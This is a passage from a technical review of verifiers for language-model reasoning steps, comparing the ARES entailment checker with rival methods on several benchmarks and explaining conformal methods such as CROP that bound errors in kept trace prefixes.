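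You and colleagues built the other two datasets so that errors would propagate. In ClaimTrees, the base claims are a starting symbol and a shuffled list of rules such as H3 → AZ, which means that AZ can be derived from H3. A trace applies one rule after another. The researchers delete one rule from the base claims but leave the trace unchanged, so the step that uses the missing rule and every step after it are unsound. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the entailment model cannot rely on facts it learned in training.

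CaptainCookRecipes does the same with cooking. Its base claims list the ingredients and the order in which certain actions must happen. The researchers remove one ingredient at random, so every step that needs it becomes unsound, as does every step that depends on those steps.

### Macro-F1

The measure is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for unsound steps and one for sound steps. For unsound steps, precision $P$ is the share of flagged steps that are unsound, and recall $R$ is the share of unsound steps that the checker flags. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. The same calculation for sound steps gives the other F1.

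Suppose 80 of 100 steps are sound and a checker labels all 100 as sound. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for sound steps and 0 for unsound ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. If half the steps were unsound, the same checker's macro-F1 would be 0.33.

The researchers tuned every checker's cut-off on labelled examples, so the results apply to users who already have some labelled traces from the same dataset.

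### What each checker sees

The rival checkers differ mainly in the text they give the model. Entail-Prev and Entail-Base use an entailment model, as ARES does, but with fixed premises. Entail-Prev uses all earlier claims as premises, while Entail-Base uses only the base claims. The judge reads the whole trace at once and scores every step.

The other four come from two older suites of automatic measures. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, define 18 measures, and You and colleagues use the two that look for contradictions. Applied to a single step $h_i$, the first is

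$$1-\max_{j<i}\,p_{\text{contr}}(h_i,h_j),$$

where $p_{\text{contr}}$ is a model's probability that two statements contradict each other. The second compares the step with each sentence of the problem instead of each earlier step. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, divide each step into premises and a conclusion. Their intra-step score is the probability that the conclusion follows from the premises stated in that same step. Their inter-step score is one minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts a statement in the problem or an earlier conclusion.

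The table shows how You and colleagues judge each method on three criteria: whether it is robust to earlier errors, whether it is causal (unaffected by later steps) and whether its premises are sufficient.

| Checker | What it uses to check a step | Robust | Causal | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Random selections of earlier claims | yes | yes | yes |
| Entail-Prev | All earlier claims | no | yes | yes |
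| Entail-Base | Base claims only | yes | yes | no |
| ROSCOE-Self | Earlier steps, one at a time | no | yes | no |
| ROSCOE-Source | Sentences of the problem, one at a time | no | yes | no |
| ReCEval-Intra | Premises stated within the step | yes | yes | no |
| ReCEval-Inter | Problem statements and earlier conclusions, one at a time | no | yes | no |
| Judge | The whole trace, later steps included | no | no | yes |

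The entry for ROSCOE-Source looks wrong. It should count as robust, because it does not use the earlier steps and so errors in them cannot affect it. The "yes" for ARES depends on the entailment model detecting the early error.

The faulty fraction trace shows how comparing claims in pairs can miss an error. Its answer, $x=5$, is consistent with the statement about the denominator and with the statement that the fraction equals 2/5, but it contradicts the two together. Checking for contradictions also misses any claim that is unsupported but not contradicted.

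### Results with GPT-4o-mini

| Checker | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.633 | 0.72 |
| Entail-Prev | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 | 0.428 | 0.55 |
| Entail-Base | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.57 |
| ROSCOE-Self | 0.489 | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.49 |
| ROSCOE-Source | 0.570 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.47 |
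| ReCEval-Intra | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.336 | 0.396 | 0.43 |
| ReCEval-Inter | 0.465 | 0.483 | 0.513 | 0.361 | 0.46 |
| Judge | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.55 |

ARES averages 72.1%. The paper's abstract reports a lead of 8.2 points, which appears to compare ARES with the best rival on each dataset separately. No single rival matches those scores on every dataset, and ARES is about 15 points ahead of Entail-Base, which has the next-highest average.

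Most of ARES's lead comes from ClaimTrees, where it scores 90.3% and the second-place judge scores 62.8%. On the other three datasets, ARES is less than 2 points ahead of the best rival on average. It is level with the judge on PRMBench (64.0% against 64.3%) and with Entail-Prev on DeltaBench (70.8% against 69.9%), since these gaps are smaller than the 1 to 3 points by which scores vary between test splits.

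DebugML describes the judge as matching ARES on DeltaBench, but the paper's table gives the judge a score of 0.381, and the method that comes close to ARES is Entail-Prev. You et al. attribute the judge's low score to the length of the traces. The judge also sometimes returned the wrong number of scores for the claims.

(He and colleagues report a best score of only 40.8% on DeltaBench. They compute F1 for the erroneous sections of each trace and average over traces, so their figure is not comparable with the 0.708 for ARES.)

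### Results with Qwen3-4B

With the smaller open-weight model, ARES beats every rival on only one dataset:

| Dataset | ARES | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.636 | 0.675 (judge) |
| DeltaBench | 0.498 | 0.579 (Entail-Base) |
| ClaimTrees | 0.723 | 0.521 (Entail-Base) |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.517 | 0.601 (ROSCOE-Self) |

Entailment-based scoring comes sixth of the eight checkers on DeltaBench. It comes second on CaptainCookRecipes, but five of the other seven checkers there have a recall of exactly 0.500 in every split, which is what a checker gets by giving every step the same verdict.

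ARES has the highest score in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The ARES paper reports five, presumably because it includes the near-tie on PRMBench.

### Four claims from ClaimTrees

One ClaimTrees example shows where the large gain comes from. The trace starts from D8 and reaches H3 at claim 5 and AZ at claim 6, using only rules in the list. Claim 7 uses AZ → SG, which is not in the list. Claim 8 uses SG → C6, which is in the list, but the trace never validly derived SG.

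| Claim | Truth | ARES | Entail-Prev | Entail-Base | ROSCOE-Self | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: VD → H3, derive H3 | sound | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6: H3 → AZ, derive AZ | sound | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7: AZ → SG, derive SG | unsound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8: SG → C6, derive C6 | unsound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Entail-Prev and the judge both flag the invented rule in claim 7 but then pass claim 8. Entail-Prev passes claim 8 because it includes claim 7 among the premises, and claim 8 does follow from claim 7. ARES gives claim 7 a score of 0, so it never includes claim 7 among the premises for claim 8.

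Entail-Base rejects claim 8 but also rejects claim 5, which is several rules away from the starting symbol. It accepts claim 6, one rule further on, so its verdicts here are inconsistent. ROSCOE-Self passes all four claims because none contradicts an earlier one. ARES scores the sound claims at about 0.8 rather than 1, at least partly because it leaves out each base claim 5% of the time.

A 16-step example from CaptainCookRecipes follows the same pattern. The missing ingredient in this omelette recipe is cilantro, and its absence makes 12 of the steps unsound. Entail-Prev rejects the first four of these and passes the last eight, while the judge passes all 16 steps. ARES classifies every step correctly, but its overall score of 0.633 on this dataset shows that this is not typical.

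### Longer traces

The gap grows with the length of the trace. You and colleagues tested ClaimTrees at five lengths, here with ARES always including the base claims:

| Steps | ARES | Entail-Prev | Entail-Base | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.616 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.499 | 0.482 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.486 | 0.385 |

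The paper reports that ARES scores 89% or above on traces of up to 50 steps. These figures match that claim except at five steps, where the score is slightly below 89%.

The dataset's design makes the decline unavoidable for Entail-Prev. On a 50-step trace that uses the missing rule at step 26, Entail-Prev with an error-free entailment model would pass the 25 sound steps, reject step 26, and pass the remaining 24 unsound steps because each follows from the one before. Its F1 would be 0.68 for sound steps and 0.08 for unsound ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.38, close to the measured 0.340. ClaimTrees therefore shows that ARES does what it was designed to do, but provides little evidence about how often real traces fail in this way.

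The difference between ARES and the judge is smaller on traces that combine several starting points. With five starting points and a depth of five, ARES scores 0.920 and the judge 0.881, and both scores vary by more than 0.1 between splits.

### Why the gain shrinks on ordinary problems

In a control experiment to isolate the cause of ARES's advantage, You et al. inserted steps that use non-existent rules but that no later step relies on. With one such step among five valid ones, ARES scores 0.965, Entail-Prev 0.982 and the judge 1.000. ARES therefore has no advantage over either method when errors don't propagate.

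PRMBench has few labelled propagated errors. On average, an item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are erroneous, and the first error comes at step 7.8. Four or five of the steps after the first error are therefore labelled "correct". If some of those steps do rely on the error, rejecting them lowers ARES's score. PRMBench also includes errors that are not failures of entailment. About a quarter of the items test for redundant or circular steps, and a redundant step can follow from its premises.

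DeltaBench has a similar problem. You et al. say that error propagation in naturally occurring datasets is limited and that annotators do not always mark it. The models that produced DeltaBench's reasoning chains also recheck their work and try new strategies, and an error in an abandoned attempt does not affect a later attempt that doesn't use it.

Earlier results from Prasad and colleagues show the same gap between planted and natural errors. On traces with planted hallucinations, their scores correlated with the errors at 0.89, up from 0.62 for ROSCOE. On model-written traces with human ratings of overall quality, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.36 on one dataset and from 0.19 to 0.22 on another.

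Propagated errors may still be common in real traces but left unlabelled. These datasets cannot show whether they are, because a checker that correctly rejects an unlabelled propagated error gets the same penalty as one that rejects a good step.

### ARES on top of a process reward model

You and colleagues also built ARES on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics.

| Checker | PRMBench | ClaimTrees, 10 steps | CaptainCookRecipes |
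|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model alone | 0.749 | 0.594 | 0.552 |
| ARES built on it | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.543 |
| Entail-Prev built on it | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.546 |

On PRMBench, which contains the kind of material the process reward model was made for, the model does slightly better alone. It also beats every checker that uses GPT-4o-mini. On ClaimTrees, ARES adds 14 points to its score. But Entail-Prev adds 12 points while keeping every earlier claim as a premise, so most of the improvement must come from framing the question as an entailment problem. Dropping doubtful claims accounts for perhaps 2 points.

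### Choosing between two solutions

A user may want the better of two solutions rather than a list of errors. You et al. tested this use on pairs from PRMBench, each an original solution and its altered version. When they compared final-step scores, ARES picked the original 66% of the time and Entail-Prev 24%. When they compared average scores over all steps, ARES picked the original 73% of the time and Entail-Prev 79%.

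Part of ARES's lead on the final-step test may come from having finer-grained scores rather than better ones. Random guessing would pick the original 50% of the time, but the seven rivals picked it only 6% to 31% of the time. If they really preferred altered solutions that strongly, reversing their choices would be a useful way to find errors. Ties are a likelier explanation. If a checker gives both final steps a score of 1.00 and a tie counts as a failure, its result can fall below chance. ARES rarely gives two steps exactly the same score because it averages over many premise sets.

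The step-average result is also uncertain. The reported errors of about 0.045 correspond to roughly 100 pairs, which is too few to reliably distinguish 79% from 73%.

### What it costs

The number of queries ARES needs varies widely, even when it reuses repeated answers. On five-step ClaimTrees, it needs about 7 per claim (0.03 of the theoretical number). On a DeltaBench trace with 16 claims, it needs about 90 per claim (0.31), or over 1,400 in all. Entail-Prev needs one query per claim, and the judge needs one for the entire trace. ARES scores 0.708 on DeltaBench and Entail-Prev scores 0.699, so the extra queries improve the score very little there.

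Loosening the margin $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 avoids most of the runs. The score then falls from 0.931 to 0.922 on ten-step ClaimTrees and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench, and rises slightly on CaptainCookRecipes. On PRMBench it falls from 0.640 to 0.595, which removes its lead over Entail-Prev, at 0.596.

### Work since 2025

All these results come from small models one or two generations old. No one seems to have published a rerun of ARES with 2026 models, and the result is hard to predict. A better entailment model should raise ARES's scores, but a better judge might detect on its own that a ClaimTrees trace uses a missing rule.

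Several papers from 2026 address what text a checker should see. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a language model to read everything before a step and pick out the step's premises. It then translates steps into constraints for Z3, a program that tests logical consistency. The method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* checks whether a block of reasoning follows from the verified part of the trace and whether the move to the next block is coherent. This departs from the causal criterion because later text can help expose an earlier mistake.

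*ARBOR* (2026) tracks the state of the reasoning in traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems. Experts confirmed 78% of the deductions it flagged as unsupported, compared with 9% of those flagged by a process reward model and 11% of those flagged by a method based on the model's confidence in its own words. This fits the view that a step is hard to check without tracking what the trace has already established, but the comparison did not include ARES.

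Better labels would help as much as better checkers. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, separates new mistakes from propagated ones. Its annotators mark a step wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and they record the original error as the cause. But a step that only restates the earlier error counts as correct, whereas ARES would normally give it a low score.

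## How can labelled examples bound the errors that slip through?

Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes (CROP), a method from Cheung and colleagues, keeps the opening steps of a trace, called the prefix. It uses labelled calibration traces to bound how often the prefix contains an error.

CROP applies conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The method extends conformal prediction, which bounds how often a set of candidate answers misses the right one. It can bound the average of any loss that has a maximum value and never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is the share of a gut polyp that a program fails to mark on a medical image. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

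### When a prefix fails

Suppose a verifier gives each step $t$ a risk score $R_t$, with higher numbers for steps more likely to be wrong. For a cut-off $\lambda$, CROP keeps

$$M_\lambda=\max\{m: R_t\le\lambda \text{ for every } t\le m\}$$

steps from the start of the trace. The loss $L_\lambda$ is 1 if any of those steps has an error label and 0 otherwise. A prefix with one wrong step costs as much as a prefix with five, and an empty prefix costs nothing. Errors that the annotators missed do not count.

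Raising the cut-off can only lengthen the prefix, and a wrong step that has entered the prefix stays in it. The loss for a given trace therefore switches from 0 to 1 at most once. If the first error is at step $f$, the switch happens at

$$b=\max_{t\le f}R_t,$$

the highest risk score up to and including that step. Suppose the five steps of the faulty fraction trace have risk scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.10. The first error is at step 3, so $b=0.40$. Any cut-off below 0.40 keeps at most the two correct steps, and any cut-off from 0.40 upward lets in the miscopied fraction. A trace with no errors never fails, so its $b$ is infinite.

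The scores and labels after the first error do not affect $b$, so CROP can calibrate on datasets whose annotators marked only the first error in each trace.

### Choosing the cut-off

Let $F(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration traces, out of $n$, whose prefix would contain an error at cut-off $\lambda$. From a list of candidates fixed in advance, CROP picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1+F(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

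If no candidate qualifies, it keeps no steps of any trace.

With 199 calibration traces and $\alpha=0.05$, the rule requires $1+F(\lambda)\le10$, so it allows at most 9 failures. Suppose the candidates give these counts:

| Cut-off $\lambda$ | Calibration failures $F(\lambda)$ | $(1+F)/200$ | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.0% | yes |
| 0.10 | 6 | 3.5% | yes |
| 0.15 | 9 | 5.0% | yes |
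| 0.20 | 10 | 5.5% | no |
| 0.30 | 16 | 8.5% | no |

CROP picks 0.15. Cheung and colleagues print a scored trace on which to try it. James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the percentage chance that a random card is a water card. The trace begins with a total of 90 cards (risk score 0.004) and then finds that 32 water cards remain (0.000). The third step gives the new total as $90+14=104$ (0.473), which leaves out the 8 lost cards. Since 0.473 is above 0.15, CROP keeps two steps and withholds the other six. (The researchers' own calibration gave a cut-off of 0.156, with the same result.)

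Some withheld steps have very low risk scores, such as 0.023 for $(32/104)\times100=30.77$, because they follow correctly from the wrong total. CROP discards them anyway because they come after the first high-risk step. A repair model given the problem and the two kept steps found the right total, 96, and answered 33%.

CROP only counts how many calibration traces would fail at each cut-off and does not treat the risk scores as probabilities, so a calibrated cut-off can look alarmingly high. For one set of arithmetic problems it was 0.995, and in the printed example a correct step with a risk score of 0.959 passes.

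### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the new trace with the calibration traces. The example has 200 traces in all, each with its own switch point $b_i$.

At most 9 calibration traces fail at the chosen cut-off $\hat\lambda$, meaning that their switch points $b_i$ are at or below $\hat\lambda$. If the new trace also fails, it is one of at most 10 traces out of 200 with switch points at or below $\hat\lambda$, so it must rank among the ten lowest, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, the new trace is equally likely to hold any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it fails is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

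For general $n$ and $\alpha$, let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. The same argument gives

$$\Pr\big(L_{\hat\lambda}(\text{new trace})=1\big)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The 1 in the numerator of the rule allows for the possibility that the new trace fails, and it also sets a minimum number of labelled traces. Even a cut-off with no calibration failures must satisfy $1/(n+1)\le\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.05$ no cut-off qualifies with fewer than 19 traces. With exactly 19, a single failure disqualifies a cut-off, and the prefixes may be very short. A target of 1% needs at least 99 traces.

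The proof also requires the team to fix the verifier and the list of candidate cut-offs before seeing the calibration labels. If the team trained the verifier on the calibration traces, its scores would probably fit those traces better than new ones, and the new trace would no longer be equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking.

### Errors among the prefixes that CROP returns

A user might prefer a bound on the share of non-empty returned prefixes that contain an error. The proof does not cover that share because loosening the cut-off can raise or lower it. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, makes this point about verifiers that accept or reject whole traces. If a verifier accepts ten traces and one is wrong, the error rate among accepted traces is 10%. If a looser cut-off lets in ten more traces, all correct, the rate falls to 5%.

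Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) prove that when the loss can both rise and fall as the cut-off changes, the rule can give an average loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the cut-off chosen from $n$ examples can then be less cautious than the one that all $n+1$, including the new one, would give, which cannot happen when the loss moves only one way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker bound for the general case, which adds an excess of order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$ to the target for $m$ candidate cut-offs. With 101 candidates and 199 traces, this excess is about 0.15 before any constant, three times a 5% target.

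CROP avoids the problem by counting every empty prefix as a success. If it returned a non-empty prefix for only one trace in five, a 5% bound would allow a quarter of those prefixes to contain an error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, CROP returned an empty prefix for only 6.4% of test traces, so counting them as successes made little difference. The failure rate was 5.1% across all traces and about 5.4% across those with a non-empty prefix.

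The same method also works for final answers. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and Yu, 2026) combines several traces into one answer and bounds the probability that the system answers and is wrong. On GSM8K, the system abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and answered 90.1% of the others correctly. Majority voting was right 82.3% of the time. The bound does not cover errors in the reasoning steps.

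### Six datasets and five risk scores

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six datasets with labelled steps. Two of them, Arithmetic and GSM8K, use traces from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). The other four are ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd, PRMBench and PRM800K. The researchers used 60% of the traces to train any score that needed training, 20% to calibrate and 20% to test, and repeated this over 10 or 20 random splits.

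They compared five risk scores. The first was a random number. The second, a "surface" score, used logistic regression on visible features such as a step's length, position and digit count. The third, a "trace" score, added summaries of a language model's confidence and internal activity. The fourth was one minus the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that You and colleagues had also combined with ARES. The fifth combined the trace features with that model's score.

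The table shows the average percentage of each trace that CROP kept at $\alpha=0.05$:

| Dataset | Steps labelled wrong | Random | Surface | Trace | Process reward model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.4% | 62.0 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| GSM8K | 7.3% | 27.2 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 81.7 | 63.1 |
| ProcessBench | 6.6% | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.6% | 2.5 | 7.8 | 28.1 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
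| PRMBench | 15.9% | 8.7 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| PRM800K | 4.2% | 20.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 67.2 | 89.5 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, between 4.1% and 5.4% of test traces failed, close to the 5% target. These include results for the random score, so meeting the target is not evidence that a verifier is good. An uninformative score usually keeps only a short prefix. On Math-Shepherd, where almost half the steps are wrong, the random score kept 2.5% of the average trace. On Arithmetic, it kept 62%, because errors are rare enough there that even random scoring can keep many steps without exceeding the target.

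The two exceptions are the process reward model on Math-Shepherd and PRMBench, where it kept very little and under 1% of traces failed. On these datasets the candidate cut-offs were 0.01 apart. Many wrong steps probably had risk scores below 0.01, so that even the smallest increase in the cut-off would have exceeded the budget. More closely spaced cut-offs might have let the model keep more.

The PRM800K results also warrant some caution. On that dataset, a score based only on surface features kept 89.0% of the average trace, far more than the process reward model did. A step's position and length evidently predict its label there, but may not in other datasets.

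### A better ranking can give a shorter prefix

Researchers usually compare verifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On GSM8K, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the process reward model alone (0.881 against 0.866), but CROP kept only 63.1% of the average trace when it used the combined score, compared with 81.7% when it used the process reward model alone.

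AUROC pools the steps of all traces and ignores their order, whereas CROP stops at the first score above the cut-off. Suppose a correct ten-step trace has one false alarm. CROP keeps nine steps if the alarm is at step 10 and none if it is at step 1, but AUROC is the same in both cases.

Cheung and colleagues prove the point with a trace of two correct steps followed by a wrong one. One verifier gives the steps risk scores of 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and another gives 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have an AUROC of 1. The candidate cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.9, but 0.9 lets in the wrong step. At 0.5, CROP keeps no steps with the first verifier and two with the second. This difference depends on having only two candidate cut-offs, since 0.75 would keep both correct steps with either verifier. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence because it used 201 candidates spread over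 the range of scores.

### Keeping part of a trace or all of it

A simpler rule accepts or rejects each trace as a whole. Cheung and colleagues calibrated such a rule with the same risk scores and the same $\alpha=0.05$. They also measured boundary deviation, which is the distance between where a rule stops and the last step before the first error, expressed as a percentage of the trace's length.

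| Dataset | Steps kept, whole trace | Steps kept, prefix | Boundary deviation, whole trace | Boundary deviation, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95.8% | 97.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.6% | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The gain in steps kept is small because most traces contain no error and both rules keep most of those traces in full. The prefix rule gains mainly by keeping the opening steps of traces that the whole-trace rule rejects. On Arithmetic, withheld correct steps account for about 2.4 points of the whole-trace rule's deviation and 0.6 points of CROP's.

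CROP may need a stricter cut-off than the whole-trace rule to meet the same target. When an early error has a low risk score but a later step has a high one, the whole-trace rule can reject the entire trace, whereas CROP would still keep the early error. Using the process reward model's scores on the two datasets combined, CROP kept 83.7% of traces in full, compared with 86.5% for the whole-trace rule, but it kept 89.8% of all steps, compared with 85.6%.

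The advantage also depends on the target. At $\alpha=0.10$ on Arithmetic, both rules kept every step, because only 8.3% of the traces contained an error. At $\alpha=0.025$ on GSM8K, the whole-trace rule kept slightly more steps (56.4% against 54.2%), although the difference was within the variation between splits.

### Repairing a trace from its prefix

A kept prefix is useful if someone can finish the solution from it. Cheung and colleagues gave four language models each problem together with the CROP prefix, and compared this with three other inputs: the problem alone, the problem with the full trace, and the problem with whatever the whole-trace rule accepted. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers:

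| Repair model | Arithmetic, best other input | Arithmetic, prefix | GSM8K, best other input | GSM8K, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 78.8 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 89.4 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

The prefix gave the best result in five of the eight settings. It was slightly worse for Gemma on GSM8K and for Llama on both datasets.

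Llama may have done worse because a Llama-family model had also written the original traces. In one problem, Becca has 12 more cards than Smendrick, who has three times as many as PJ. The original trace was correct that PJ has 47 cards, but it then gave $3\times47+12$ as 147 instead of 153. CROP withheld that step, but Llama made the same mistake when it continued from the prefix. It answered correctly when given only the problem. Among Arithmetic traces with a wrong original answer, Llama repeated that answer 12.8% of the time when given only the problem, 31.8% when given the prefix and 74.3% when given the full trace.

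Repair accuracy also fell sharply when a prefix ran past the first error. Among traces with a labelled error and a wrong final answer, repair was 5.9 points more accurate than from the problem alone when CROP stopped exactly at the last correct step. It was 20.1 points less accurate when the prefix included the error, but still 5.7 points more accurate when CROP stopped too early.

Output limits may exaggerate the gain from a prefix over the problem alone, because a prefix leaves the model less to write. In all four successful repairs that the researchers print, the model working from the problem alone reached its limit of 160 or 192 tokens (short pieces of text). In one of them, it had already calculated the right answer, 6, but it kept writing and the scoring program read a later number.

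Other work also suggests that it matters to stop before the error. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed traces from Qwen3-4B at ten points and generated 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, continuations from early cuts often reached a correct answer, but after some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that when the original reasoning is already flawed, a model that restarts partway through it typically continues along similar lines.

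How the model receives the prefix also matters. Jeon and colleagues found that adding an instruction such as "Solve with a different way" to the model's own text made little difference, while putting the same words in a new user message worked much better. Their system learns where to cut the reasoning using only final answers, so it needs no step labels, but it does not bound the errors in the part it keeps.

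*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates a continuous stretch of steps to contain the decisive error with a chosen probability. The method was applied to failed runs by teams of AI agents, and each run was restarted from the beginning of the stretch. With the probability set to 80%, the restarted agents succeeded 77%, 68% and 75% of the time on three versions of a maths dataset. Restarting from the single most suspicious step gave 76%, 67% and 71%, so the guarantee added control over coverage but raised success rates by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

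### What a 5% average can hide

The 5% target applies to all traces, including correct ones. In Arithmetic and GSM8K together, about 14% of traces (402 of 2,819) contain a labelled error, so a rule that fails on 5% of all traces can fail on about a third of the faulty ones. Cheung and colleagues measured failure rates of 29.9%, 38.1% and 29.8% for faulty traces whose first error came in the first, middle and last third of the trace. On Arithmetic alone, where errors are rarer, CROP met its target but failed on about half of the faulty traces. Users who mainly want to catch errors need to set $\alpha$ well below the share of traces they expect to be faulty.

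The risk is also higher for some kinds of trace. With cut-offs calibrated on each dataset as a whole, the failure rate rose with length:

| Steps in the trace | Traces that failed |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | 2.8% |
| 6–7 | 4.8% |
| 8–9 | 4.8% |
| 10 or more | 9.7% |

Arithmetic problems showed a similar pattern. The failure rate was just over 2% at the two lowest levels of difficulty, 5.6% at the next and 7.3% at the highest. Longer and harder problems produce more faulty traces, so a single cut-off has to catch more errors. A team can calibrate separate cut-offs for long and short traces, because length is known when CROP is used. It can't do this for early and late errors, because the verifier is being used to find their position.

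### Using ARES to supply the risk score

CROP accepts any step score, so a team could use one minus the ARES estimate, $R_t=1-\hat\tau_t$, although this was not among the five scores tested in the experiments. The CROP bound would hold if the team fixed the entailment model, its prompt and the number of sampling runs in advance, and treated calibration and new traces the same way. On average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of traces would then have a labelled error in the kept prefix.

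This would remedy the main weakness of You and colleagues' theorem, which is that it holds even if the entailment model approves everything. Such a model would give every step a risk score of 0, so every non-negative cut-off would keep every trace in full. If more than a few calibration traces contained errors, no such cut-off would qualify and CROP would keep nothing. The bound would also hold with few sampling runs, although noisier scores would probably shorten the prefixes. An ARES score of 0.95 would still not mean that a particular step has a 95% chance of being sound.

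However, ARES may not be the best score for this purpose. Its main advantage is detecting propagated errors, but these come after the first error, when the prefix has already stopped or failed. Before the first error, every earlier step is sound, so a simpler check that uses all earlier claims as premises would work as well with far fewer queries. ARES scores can also fall steadily along a correct trace when each inference is slightly uncertain, which would make CROP stop too soon. They seem better suited to a rule that can drop a bad step and keep later steps that do not rely on it.

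## What if a step depends on some earlier steps and not others?

CROP, the prefix method of Cheung and colleagues, discards everything after the first suspicious step, including later steps that don't depend on it. A filter that deletes individual steps could keep more of the trace, but it might also delete a step that one of the remaining steps depends on. The first conformal filter of this kind did not account for this because it was mainly used to check facts, which often don't depend on each other.

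### Removing claims one at a time

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality. In this method, GPT-4 splits an answer into separate claims, then writes five more answers to the same question. A claim scores higher if more of these five answers support it. The method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a shorter answer.

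To choose the threshold, people label the claims in $n$ answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold such that no false claim survives at that threshold or any higher one. It then picks a threshold high enough for $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ of the $n$ answers, which is 46 out of 50 when $\alpha=0.1$. If the new answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, its shortened version contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$.

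Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 of GPT-4's answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. About 75% of the answers contained no false claim. Filtering out about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and stricter thresholds raised it to 95%. In one problem, GPT-4 had to evaluate $i^5+i^{-25}+i^{45}$ and gave all three powers as $i$, although $i^{-25}=-i$. The filter deleted the wrong value and left a partial solution with one power still to evaluate.

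Later in 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès) made the guarantee adaptive. Its method can lower the guaranteed level of correctness for some questions instead of deleting most of the answer, but it still evaluates each claim separately.

### A missing step

A problem printed by Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, shows why this fails for reasoning. The points $(2,-5)$, $(p,-14)$, $(p+2,-17)$ and $(13,q)$ lie on a straight line, and the task is to find $p+q$. The last two columns compare the claim-by-claim filter with the one that Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose:

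| Step | Claim | Correct | Claim by claim | Using dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is $-3/2$ | yes | kept | kept |
| 2 | The slope is also $-9/(p-2)$ | yes | deleted | kept |
| 3 | Setting these equal gives $-3/2=-9/(p-2)$ | yes | kept | kept |
| 4 | So $p=8$ | yes | deleted | deleted |
| 5 | The slope is also $(q+5)/11$ | yes | kept | kept |
| 6 | Setting this equal to $-3/2$ gives $-3/2=(q+5)/11$ | yes | kept | kept |
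| 7 | So $q=-16.5$ | no | deleted | deleted |
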